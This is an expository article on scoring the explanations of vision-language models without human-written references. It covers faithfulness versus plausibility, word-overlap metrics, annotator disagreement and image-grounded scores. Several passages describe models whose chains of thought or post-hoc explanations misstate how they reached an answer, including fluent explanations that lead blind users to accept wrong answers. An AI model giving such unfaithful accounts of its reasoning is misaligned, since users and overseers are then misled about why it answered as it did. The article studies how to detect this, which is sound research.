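# Scoring vision-language model explanations without human-written references

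## What a vision-language explanation is and what it can be scored against

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. A VLM can also produce an explanation, which gives its reasons for an answer in natural language. Explanations matter most to readers who cannot check the answer. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) considers blind and low-vision users, who receive the answer and the explanation without the image. A fluent explanation can persuade these users to accept a wrong answer.

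An explanation is free text, so no answer key settles whether it is good. Researchers have often scored explanations by comparing them with a human-written reference. People have to write those references first, and an explanation that resembles a person's reasons may not reflect what led the model to its answer. Measures that don't need references check the explanation against the image, change the image and ask the model again, or test whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's other answers.

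### From image and question to answer and explanation

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a modern VLM into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), in many designs one for each small square patch. A language model processes the question and generates the output. A fusion mechanism connects the two so that the language model can use the image vectors as it generates text. In the basic design described in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), the image vectors come right before the text vectors. The language model then predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already generated.

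The model produces its explanation by this same process, as more predicted text. It has no separate component that inspects its workings and reports on them.

In an invented example, a photo shows a cup, and the question is "Is the drink hot?" The model answers "Yes" and explains, "Steam is rising from the cup." A person wrote the reference explanation "The coffee has just been poured" for the same photo and answer.

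The model may have arrived at its two pieces of text in either order. Write I for the image, Q for the question, a for the answer and E for the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer:

a ~ p(a | I, Q), then E ~ p(E | I, Q, a)

The first expression means that the model draws its answer from a probability distribution that depends on the image and the question. The model generates "Yes" before the sentence about steam, so that sentence cannot have caused the answer and at best describes something that did.

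A chain of thought reverses the order. The model writes its reasoning first, perhaps "Steam is rising from the cup. Steam comes off hot liquids", and then the answer:

E ~ p(E | I, Q), then a ~ p(a | I, Q, E)

The answer here formally depends on the explanation, but I and Q are still to the right of the bar, so the model can also use them directly. A chain of thought is therefore not necessarily a true account of how the model reached its answer. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortcut, in which features inside the model lead directly to the answer and the written chain is a justification that the answer didn't depend on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds that researchers introduced chain-of-thought reasoning mainly to improve model performance. Explanation was a secondary use, and a coherent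 chain may still rationalise an answer after the fact.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most of this field relies on a distinction from work on text-only systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier authors had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's answer. An explanation can have either without the other. For instance, a system trained on human-written explanations will learn to write similar ones, but that training does not tie them to how the system reaches its decisions.

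Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, because the judge would have distrusted a clumsy one.

Two of their guidelines concern scoring. They argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject human-provided gold labels, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. If the model had answered "No" to the question about the drink, an accurate explanation of that mistake would score badly against the reference about freshly poured coffee, which supports a different answer.

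Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree rather than as yes or no. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information. For example, "Steam is rising from the cup" summarizes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Someone will always find an input on which the explanation doesn't match the model's computation. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

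Nobody has a readable record of the model's reasoning process, so we can't compare the explanation with that process directly. Every measure therefore compares the explanation with something else.

### Four standards of comparison

The traditional method is to check whether an explanation resembles a human reference, the reason a person gave. Sun classes such comparisons as a way to assess human-facing qualities, including plausibility. In the cup example, both sentences are sensible reasons for answering "Yes", but they share only the word "the", so the score depends heavily on how similarity is measured. References also cost money and vary between writers. Even a perfect match would show only that the model had given the kind of reason people give.

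When the image is the standard, an explanation is scored on visual grounding, which is whether its claims about the picture are true. A scorer looks for steam in the photo and checks that it comes from the cup and not from a kettle behind it. Only some sentences can be checked this way. Uppaal and colleagues sort the steps of a chain of thought into perception steps, which make claims about the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions from them, and they check only the perception steps. "Steam comes off hot liquids" is general knowledge that a photo of a cup can't confirm. The human reference would also be hard to verify, because a still photo can hardly show that somebody has *just* poured the coffee.

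The names for this standard are confusing. He and colleagues call it "visual fidelity", Uppaal and colleagues "visual faithfulness", and Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, "perceptual faithfulness". All three terms refer to whether an explanation is faithful to the picture, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the model. A scorer could check the claim about steam without knowing what the model answered, so the check can reveal little about why the model gave that answer.

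An explanation can also be scored by how well it helps an observer predict the model's answers, which is called simulatability. In the simplest version, the observer has to reproduce the answer that the explanation accompanies. *WeNLEX* (2026), which covers explanations of chest X-rays, uses this version with a second model as the observer. This is too easy for the cup, since anybody who reads about rising steam will guess "Yes". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test for text-only models, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For the cup, the observer might have to predict the answer for a photo of the same cup without steam. An observer who knows only that the model first answered "Yes" might well guess "Yes" again, but the explanation suggests "No". If the model does answer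 "No", the explanation has improved the prediction. The score is the size of that improvement over many such cases.

The observer has to predict the model's answer, which is a different task from working out whether the drink is hot. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of confusing the two tasks by describing a fictional system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, so an explanation can be useful to the reader without being faithful.

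The remaining standard is the model's own behaviour when its input changes. The tester changes the input in a specified way, producing a counterfactual input, and asks again. For the cup, the obvious change is to erase the steam and leave everything else alone. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) develops this idea for VLMs, editing the visual feature that an explanation cites. Behavioural faithfulness is the agreement between what an explanation implies the model will do and what it does under such a test.

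If the answer changes to "No" once the steam is removed, the explanation passes. If it stays "Yes", that counts against the explanation, but not decisively. The model may have had a second sufficient reason, such as a coffee machine in the background, and "Steam is rising from the cup" does not rule out other evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg point out, without necessarily endorsing the assumption, that tests which erase the supposedly important parts of an input assume that those parts contribute independently.

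Scoring an explanation against an observer's predictions is closely related to scoring it against the model's behaviour, since the model's later answers determine the score in both cases. In a prediction test, the observer works out what the explanation implies, using whatever skill and background knowledge they have, whereas in a counterfactual test the tester has already done this by choosing what to edit.

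### Where the standards come apart

Suppose the photo does show steam. The explanation is then true of the image, and most readers would find it convincing. Suppose also that the model answers "Yes" to this question whenever a cup is in view, because in its training data people mostly asked it about hot drinks. Parcalabescu and Frank describe real shortcuts of this sort: if "two" is the most frequent answer to questions beginning "How many", a model can often be right without using the image. The model in our example would still answer "Yes" if the steam were erased from the photo or ice cubes were added to the cup. Its explanation is well grounded and supports a correct answer, but it is unfaithful because the steam played no part in producing that answer.

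Conversely, an explanation can give a bad reason for an answer and still correctly report what the answer depended on. Suppose a model has learned to associate red cups with hot drinks. Asked whether a drink is hot, it answers "Yes" and explains, "The cup is red." When the tester recolours the cup blue, the answer changes to "No". The explanation passes the test, even though a cup's colour is no reason to believe that the drink is hot. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, call their criterion "behavioral rather than normative" for this reason. They count a claim as faithful when it matches what the model does, even if the model is wrong to do it. A developer looking for faults would learn more from the explanation about the red cup than from a well-written sentence about steam.

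A faithful explanation can still be false of the image. For example, the model may mistake a fold of white curtain behind the cup for steam and answer "Yes" because of it. In a similar case from Li and colleagues, a nearby yellow bus leads a model to wrongly describe a bicycle as yellow, and the model then gives that colour as its answer. A single overall grade would not separate faithfulness to the model from accuracy about the image, so some researchers report several scores. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) scores an explanation separately for its grounding in the image, its consistency with the model's decision and how sensitive the decision is to the explanation.

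Self-consistency is agreement among a model's own outputs. The model that answers "Yes" and cites steam, then answers "No" when the steam is gone, is self-consistent. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and object that behavioural tests establish only self-consistency. In the cup example, the answer might depend on any pale blur in the upper half of the photo, while the explanation mentions steam because that is what people write about hot drinks. Erasing the steam also erases the blur, so the answer changes and the outputs agree, even though the explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

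Whichever standard a researcher picks, a person or a model has to read the explanation, because a program that only matches words cannot tell that "vapour over the mug" refers to the steam a tester has just erased. An LLM judge is a language model or VLM that follows grading instructions to compare the explanation with the chosen material and return a score or verdict. Most automatic measures use an LLM judge because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, it can grade large test sets without human annotators. However, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that VLM judges often make little use of the image.

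## Human-written references: what they cost, where annotators disagree, what they miss

For visual questions, the datasets of human references are either fairly small or adapted from text that people wrote for another purpose.

### How researchers collected the references

VQA-X, one of the small datasets, contains human-written explanations for part of VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs. Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) counted 41,817 explanations, averaging about eleven words, for 32,886 questions in *CLEVR-X*. Most training questions have one explanation, and the validation and test questions have about three. A-OKVQA, whose questions require knowledge from outside the picture, also includes human-written rationales.

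The much larger e-SNLI-VE has more than 430,000 explanations, one for each item. For each item, a model sees a photo and a sentence and decides whether the photo shows the sentence to be true (entailment), shows it to be false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers built the dataset for *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark that compared the explanations of four models on three datasets.

Most of these explanations come from people who never saw the photo. The annotators compared the sentence with a caption, and researchers later replaced the caption with the photo it described. A photo holds more information than one caption, so this caused errors. For example, one caption described a man and woman getting married without saying whether they were inside a church, but other captions of the same photo mention sunlight and an open-air wedding. In a hand-checked sample of 535 items, 38.6%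 of the neutral labels were wrong. The researchers also judged 36% of the merged explanations incorrect and only 42% both correct and relevant.

Automatic filters removed many bad items from e-SNLI-VE. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 2,060 workers annotated the neutral items in the validation and test sets. For every item, three workers each chose a label, highlighted the important words in the sentence and wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. This came to roughly 40,000 annotations for part of two small subsets. Raters still found that 17% of the e-SNLI-VE references justified the answer weakly or not at all, against 9% for VQA-X.

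Published papers give more detail about labour than about money. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, call human explanations very expensive to collect but give no figure, and *e-ViL* contains no pay rates. In the study by Salewski and colleagues, workers took more than two minutes per task, even though they only had to answer a question and choose the better of two explanations. With 1,800 tasks and three workers on each, the study needed about 200 hours of work. *e-ViL* describes human evaluation as too expensive for choosing its models' training settings and uses automatic scores instead, although its own results show that these scores correlate only weakly with human opinion.

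### Scoring by shared words

Most of these automatic scores count the words that an explanation shares with its reference. BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation, looks at sequences of up to N words:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here pₙ is the fraction of the explanation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 unless the explanation is shorter than the reference.

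In the cup example, the model explained its "Yes" with "Steam is rising from the cup", and the reference was "The coffee has just been poured". One word in six matches, so p₁ = 1/6. No two-word sequence matches, so p₂ = 0 and BLEU-4, the usual four-word version, is zero. The explanation "The coffee has just been chilled" is a terrible reason to think the drink is hot, but it differs from the reference by only one word. Its p₁ to p₄ are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and its BLEU-4 is about 0.76.

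CIDEr, a score from image captioning, gives more weight to informative words. It turns the explanation and the reference into lists of weighted counts. A sequence gets a low weight if it appears in the references for many images and a high weight if it is rare. For each sequence length n, the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, averaged over the m references:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σⱼ [g(E) · g(Rⱼ)] / [‖g(E)‖ ‖g(Rⱼ)‖]

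E is the explanation, Rⱼ is the j-th reference and g gives the weighted counts. The final score averages the results for n = 1 to 4. Even with the weighting, the sentence about steam scores lower than the one about chilled coffee, because the only word it shares with the reference is "the", which occurs almost everywhere and so gets almost no weight.

Such matches can also happen by chance. Salewski and colleagues gave each VQA-X test question an explanation drawn at random from the training set, usually about a different picture. These random explanations scored 21.6 on CIDEr, about a quarter of what two trained models scored.

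*e-ViL* compares such scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. Raters first answered the visual question, then said whether the explanation justified the answer: yes (1 point), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) or no (0). The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who answered the question wrong. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). The third dataset, VCR, contains questions about film stills that take common sense to answer.

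| Score | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

METEOR also accepts word variants and synonyms, and BERTScore compares vectors from a language model instead of words, but this flexibility helps only a little. All four scores do best on VQA-X, where many explanations are so simple that a reader could guess them from the answer, and worst on VCR, where people can explain the same answer in many ways.

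The raters also judged the human references, without knowing which explanations were human. On a scale of 0 to 100, the references averaged 79.3 and the best model 68.5. That model wrote its explanations with a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so the size of the gap and the exact correlations may not hold for current VLMs. The weakness of word matching does not depend on the model, though, and a longer explanation has more ways to differ from a reference.

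In *Towards Reasoning-Aware Explainable VQA*, Vaideeswaran, Gao and colleagues (2022) found scoring errors in both directions on VQA-E, a dataset whose references were generated automatically from image captions. One generated explanation scored poorly although annotators accepted it, and another scored very high although it was wrong. They then asked annotators whether each explanation led to the model's answer. Among the 3,866 items on which at least two of three annotators agreed, 65.16% of the explanations led to the answer, 32.8% did not, and the rest contained the answer without supporting it. In 23.77% of cases, the model answered correctly but gave an explanation that the annotators rejected.

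More references per question would make word matching fairer. Salewski and colleagues measured how many each score needs, using program-generated explanations of computer-drawn scenes of blocks, balls and cylinders. BLEU-4 needed close to three references to reach 95% of its value with all of them, while CIDEr reached 95.7% with one. By that standard, the single reference in e-SNLI-VE is too few for BLEU-4. Human explanations probably need more than three, because two people may give different reasons, while the program varied only synonyms, templates and the order of objects within a 96-word vocabulary.

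### Where annotators disagree

*e-ViL* gives an example of such a difference. Asked why a girl in a picture is happy, one person may mention her big smile and another may say that her team has just scored. Both are right, but either answer would get a low word-matching score against the other. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier case from text-only question answering. Researchers wrote new explanations for the CoS-E dataset and found that these had a very low BLEU score against the original human ones.

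Some of this variation comes from lasting habits of the writer. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied two text-only tasks, each with the same four annotators throughout. In one, annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. The researchers converted each label and explanation into a vector, subtracted the part that reflected the input sentences, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. It was correct 57.3% of the time with a single annotation and 96.4% of the time with the average of 50 annotations from one person, compared with 25% for guessing. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words such as "might" and more first-person phrases.

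Habits like these can affect a reference-based score. When Chen and colleagues trained a small language model on one annotator's past work, its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with that annotator's explanations, rose from 0.159 to 0.283. Part of the gain came from choosing the same label more often, but a model can clearly improve its score by learning to write like the people who supplied the references, so a higher score is weak evidence that its reasons are better.

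People also disagree about the answers being explained. The four annotators' labels matched only moderately, and three of the *e-ViL* researchers gave the same label to 54 of 100 e-SNLI-VE items. They differed over facial expressions, matters of taste and words such as "crowded". Since such items have more than one defensible answer, they also have more than one correct explanation.

Rating a finished explanation avoids the need for a reference, but raters disagree as well. Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026), in *VISEXMEM*, present a system that scores how well a caption matches an image and explains the score. Three annotators rated its explanations and those of three other systems on the same 30 image-text pairs. Roy and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

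κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the five-point scales for correctness, grounding, clarity and usefulness, average kappa was .59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, and 89.5% of paired ratings were within one point of each other. On the yes-or-no question of whether the explanation contained unsupported facts, kappa was .42. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, because the one for the five-point scales counts near misses as partial agreement. Still, agreement on a question of fact should ideally be higher. The sample is also small, and the explanations concern captions, not answers to questions.

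In the VQA-E study, the three annotators each gave a different verdict on 869 of 4,735 items (18%). The researchers dropped those items, which makes the references look better. By majority vote, 93% of the remaining references led to the answer, but annotators gave that verdict in only 84% of all individual responses. *e-ViL* cites an earlier evaluation that used a different procedure and found that 66.5% of VQA-E references supported the answer.

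### Putting human explanations to the test

A reference-based score assumes that the human explanation is a good one. Yao and colleagues tested this by checking whether human explanations help a language model to answer correctly. They used five text-only datasets and two models, T5 and BART. For each dataset they trained one version of the model without explanations and another with the human explanation as part of the input. Their score adds two changes in accuracy:

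TREU = (A_with,with − A_without,without) + (A_without,with − A_without,without)

The first subscript says whether the model had explanations in training, and the second whether it had them in the test.

Human explanations often lowered the accuracy of a model that had not trained with them. On e-SNLI, the text dataset that supplied the explanations for e-SNLI-VE, T5's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 67.6% when Yao and colleagues added explanations only at test time, but rose to 98.1% when they added them in training as well. Both models lost accuracy on three of the five datasets with explanations only at test time, and gained on all five with explanations in training too. Yao and colleagues suspect that negations and counterexamples cause the losses, but they did not test this.

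The same explanations can therefore look harmful or very helpful, depending on how the model was trained. High accuracy is also ambiguous, since an explanation may give the answer away. Like the human ratings, this test is about reaching the correct answer, so it can't be used to tell why a model gave its answer when it hadn't seen an explanation.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, came closer to that question. Their human rationales are highlighted passages of text, not free prose, so a researcher can delete them from the input or keep them and delete everything else. They applied two measures to six text datasets. Sufficiency asks whether the highlighted words alone are enough to support the model's prediction, and comprehensiveness asks whether the prediction suffers without them:

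Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | highlighted words))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | remaining words))

In both formulas, x is the full text, ŷ is the model's prediction and p is the probability the model assigns to ŷ. A rationale that captures what the model relies on should score near 1 on both.

Human rationales often fell well short of that. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler, generally less accurate models. Better models did not rely more exclusively on the words people marked.

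Scores can be low for several reasons. One annotator highlighted only one of two insults in a comment. The other insult was enough for the model to recognise a personal attack, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. In another example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the next. A person needs only those two words to see the contradiction, but on their own they had a sufficiency of 0.002 because the model had not learned the expected rule.

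The measures also have problems. If a model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, an empty highlight looks fully sufficient, so Carton and colleagues rescale the scores against the result for empty input. Models trained on whole texts may also react oddly to fragments. A low score can mean that the annotator missed something, that the model relies on a spurious association, or that removing text distorted the model's prediction. In each case, it would be unsafe to treat the human highlight as an account of what the model did.

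### Why a match cannot establish faithfulness

A human reference gives a person's reason for finding an answer right. The person who wrote it had no access to the model and was not trying to describe it. In the earlier example, the model answers "Yes" to the question about the drink whenever a cup is in view. A faithful explanation would be "There is a cup in the picture", which gets a BLEU-4 score of zero against the reference about freshly poured coffee. Repeating the reference word for word would get a perfect score but misstate how the model reached its answer.

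Neither better word matching nor more references would solve this problem. A scorer that recognized every paraphrase would distinguish "There is a cup" from the human reason even more clearly. A list of every valid reason for thinking the drink is hot would include the steam and the freshly poured coffee, but not the mere presence of a cup, because that is a bad reason.

The references in CLEVR-X contain no human error, but they still don't describe the reasoning of the neural network under test. Each image comes with a complete record of its objects, and each question has a small program that computes the correct answer. Salewski and colleagues recorded the program's steps and turned them into sentences, which describe exactly how the program reached its answer. Of the two networks they tested, the one whose explanations matched the references better answered fewer questions correctly, 63.0%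 against 80.3%.

Reference-based scoring also tends to leave out explanations of wrong answers. Both *e-ViL* and the CLEVR-X study score explanations only where the model answered correctly, on the assumption that no explanation can justify a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, thought a model's mistakes needed explaining as much as its successes.

Human ratings also don't measure whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. *e-ViL* tested a model called RVT, which answered questions with one component and wrote explanations with another. The second component received the question, the answer and a list of objects in the image, but nothing about how the first had reached its answer. *e-ViL* also tested FME, which was designed to use the same visual features for its explanations as for its answers. Raters could not see how either model worked, so their scores could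 not reflect this difference. On average, they gave RVT's explanations 62.8 points and FME's 60.1. The gap is small, and *e-ViL* had to rebuild FME from its published description, so this is not evidence that raters prefer unfaithful explanations.

If we already knew that a model reasons as people do, we would expect it to give human reasons, and a close match with the human-written reference would count for something. Carton and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity in reasoning varies with the model, the dataset and even the label, so it needs a separate test each time.

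### What references and ratings still measure

An explanation also has to make sense to its reader, and people are well placed to judge that. The *e-ViL* raters could mark what was wrong with each explanation. Depending on the model, they found that 16% to 25% of explanations misdescribed the image, 23% to 26% did not sufficiently justify the answer and 7% to 14% were nonsense, such as "a woman is a woman". Even a faithful explanation would be of little use to most readers if it had any of these faults. The raters' verdicts also showed developers what they could improve, since the model with the richest information about the image misdescribed it least often.

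Ratings can separate good systems from bad ones even when raters do not fully agree. In a study by Roy and colleagues, raters gave the researchers' own system an average of 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and gave an older system, VIEScore, 2.13. They found unsupported content in 10.3% of the explanations from the researchers' system and 83.7% of those from VIEScore. Disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain differences that large. Researchers therefore use human ratings to validate automatic measures of these qualities.

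References are most defensible when a task has a limited set of correct reasons, as with the coloured shapes in CLEVR-X. In such tasks, a mismatch with the reference usually means the explanation omits or misstates something relevant. References are also useful for training models that need to write clearly. In *e-ViL*, training models to answer and explain together maintained or improved accuracy in all but one of the combinations tested.

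Human judgement becomes less dependable as explanations get more complicated. Salewski and colleagues showed workers a complete explanation next to one that left out a necessary object. The workers picked the complete one every time for the simplest questions, but 77% of the time for questions that involved comparing two counts.

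## Checking an explanation against the image and the rival answers

The raters in *e-ViL* mainly complained that some explanations misdescribed the image or did not justify the answer. He et al. automate both checks, using other models instead of raters and no human-written explanations. Their Visual Fidelity score is the share of an explanation's visual claims that are true of the image. Their Contrastiveness score measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the other possible answers.

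### From an explanation to two numbers

Visual Fidelity needs two models, although GPT-4o does both jobs by default. The first reads the question, the answer and the explanation, and writes yes/no questions about the visual details that the explanation mentions. "Yes" must always confirm the detail. The prompt rules out questions about anything the explanation leaves out, about people's motives, and about whether the answer is right. The second model, the verifier, gets each question with the image and replies in one word. The score is the fraction of "yes" replies:

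S_VF(E) = (number of questions answered "yes") / K

K is the number of questions, which varies from one explanation to the next.

Suppose the model in the cup example gives a longer explanation: "Steam is rising from the cup, which stands on a saucer next to a kettle." The first model might generate questions about whether steam is rising from the cup, whether the cup is on a saucer and whether a kettle is next to the cup. If the image shows the steam and the saucer but has a vase instead of a kettle, the verifier should return "yes", "yes" and "no". Visual Fidelity is then 2/3, or about 0.67.

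An explanation can be true of the image without supporting the answer. "There is a cup on the table" would get a Visual Fidelity of 1, but it gives no reason to think the drink is hot. The details a good explanation needs are hard to list in advance, so as a proxy, He and colleagues check whether the explanation rules out the other answers, which it should do if it contains the decisive details.

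To compute Contrastiveness, GPT-4o first masks every mention of an answer option in the explanation, so that the explanation can't score well by repeating its answer. It then rewrites the question and each option as a statement. An entailment model, which estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another, compares the masked explanation with each statement:

S_C(E) = P(E′ entails h₀) / Σⱼ P(E′ entails hⱼ)

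E′ is the masked explanation and h₀ is the statement for the chosen answer. The sum runs over all the options, including the chosen one.

For the cup, the statements are "The drink is hot" and "The drink is not hot". If the entailment model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, Contrastiveness is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90. For the explanation "There is a cup on the table", the model might give both statements 0.30, and the score would be 0.50. Because the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, it can be high even when both are very low. For example, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 would give 0.95.

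The two scores can be combined by taking their average, product or minimum. For the explanation with the imaginary kettle, these are 0.78, 0.60 and 0.67.

He and colleagues give a real example in which a VLM was asked what time of day a photo showed. It answered "noon", but the correct answer was "afternoon". Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building without giving the time on it, and claimed that the shadows showed the sun at its peak. Visual Fidelity was 0.50. The entailment probability was 0.98 for noon and 0.72 for afternoon, so Contrastiveness was only 0.57. Three older scores that don't use the image ranged from 0.88 to 1.00.

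### Do high scores go with correct answers?

He and colleagues tested the scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets: A-OKVQA, VizWiz and MMMU-Pro. VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own phone photos, and MMMU-Pro has harder multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. The VLMs answering the questions were LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. Their explanations were post-hoc on A-OKVQA and VizWiz and chains of thought on MMMU-Pro.

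They used two statistics. Discriminability is the average score of explanations that accompany correct answers minus the average for incorrect answers. Expected calibration error treats each score as a probability that the answer is correct. It sorts the explanations into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

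Here n_b is the number of explanations in bin b and N is the total. If 80% of the answers in the bin around 0.8 are correct, that bin adds no error.

The comparison included three scores from text-only research. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's answer, but here it was the entailment probability for the chosen answer, without dividing by the rivals. Informativeness was 1 if the explanation added anything to the question and answer, and plausibility was a model's estimate of how well the explanation fitted common sense. The first four columns of numbers show discriminability, averaged over the three VLMs, and the last shows calibration error.

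| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Overall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Informativeness | 0.017 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Plausibility | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Average of the two | 0.187 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.197 |
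| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 | 0.234 |

The product of the two new scores separated correct from incorrect answers best, and their average was best calibrated. On its own, each score separated answers only slightly better than simulatability did. Most of the product's advantage comes from A-OKVQA, and it does not hold for every model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the product averaged 0.181 over the three datasets, compared with 0.200 for simulatability.

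A VLM's own confidence is another possible signal. For LLaVA on A-OKVQA, the probability of the answer's first token had a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.164 for the product of the explanation scores. On MMMU-Pro, the token probability had a much larger error than the product, 0.356 compared with 0.144. The explanation scores therefore seem most useful on hard questions, or when a developer has no access to the model's probabilities.

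### The trouble with VizWiz

On VizWiz, seven of the eight scores, counting the three combinations, were higher on average for GPT-4o's incorrect answers than for its correct ones, the reverse of the intended pattern. The difference between the averages, correct minus incorrect, was lowest for Simulatability at −0.130 and was −0.082 for the product. Only Visual Fidelity had a positive difference, at 0.024.

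He and colleagues attribute the reversal to the answer key. GPT-4o correctly identified one photo as "downtown Toronto", but the answer was marked wrong because the accepted answers were phrases such as "tall buildings". For each VLM, an expert checked 20 answers that had been marked wrong although their explanations scored above 0.9 on Visual Fidelity. Twelve of GPT-4o's answers were valid, compared with five of Qwen's and three of LLaVA's. Such marking errors probably explain much of the reversal. The other eight GPT-4o answers were wrong even though their explanations had passed nearly every visual check.

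VizWiz also has no answer options for Contrastiveness to use as rivals, so GPT-4o generated three rival answers for each question from the image and the correct human answers. The score therefore needed no reference explanation, but it needed reference answers, which a person using a VLM in daily life would not have. The rivals could also be odd. When LLaVA mistook a bottle of bacon bits for spices, the rivals were "pen", "laser pointer" and "small torch".

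To test how much the rival answers affect the score, He and colleagues replaced the original A-OKVQA options with generated ones that were closer in meaning to the correct answer. For example, the generated options for "frosting" included "buttercream", while the original list had "paint". Contrastiveness still separated correct from incorrect answers, but its discriminability fell by about half, for example from 0.248 to 0.111 for GPT-4o. Contrastiveness scores therefore can't be compared across datasets whose options differ in difficulty.

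### Checking the checkers

Both scores depend on models that can make mistakes. Three experts checked 210 verification questions from 100 explanations. They found that 95.2% of the questions were properly based on the explanation and image, and 95.0% of the verifier's answers were correct.

Agreement on whole explanations was lower. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, rated 100 examples as pass or fail on each quality, and He and colleagues counted an automatic score of at least 0.5 as a pass. For Visual Fidelity, Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between the experts and about 0.50 between each expert and the score. For Contrastiveness, kappa was 0.46 between the experts, and 0.44 and 0.39 between the individual experts and the score.

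Part of the gap for Visual Fidelity may come from the pass mark. The experts had to fail an explanation if even one visual detail was wrong, but under Visual Fidelity an explanation with one true claim and one false one scores exactly 0.5 and passes. Such cases may be common, since the 210 questions average about two per explanation. Having so few questions also makes the score rather coarse.

He and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o as the verifier with two smaller models. Average discriminability on A-OKVQA and VizWiz was 0.109 with GPT-4o, 0.061 with Gemma-3n-E4B and 0.154 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Calibration error stayed between 0.168 and 0.197, which fits the paper's description of Visual Fidelity as stable across verifiers, but the highest discriminability was two and a half times the lowest. Researchers who report the score should therefore name the verifier they used.

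### What the scores did for people who could not see the image

The user study simulated having to rely on a VLM's description of an image. Participants saw a question, LLaVA's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure. Each version of the study had 30 online participants, who gave 300 judgements on 100 questions. LLaVA had answered 50 of the questions correctly.

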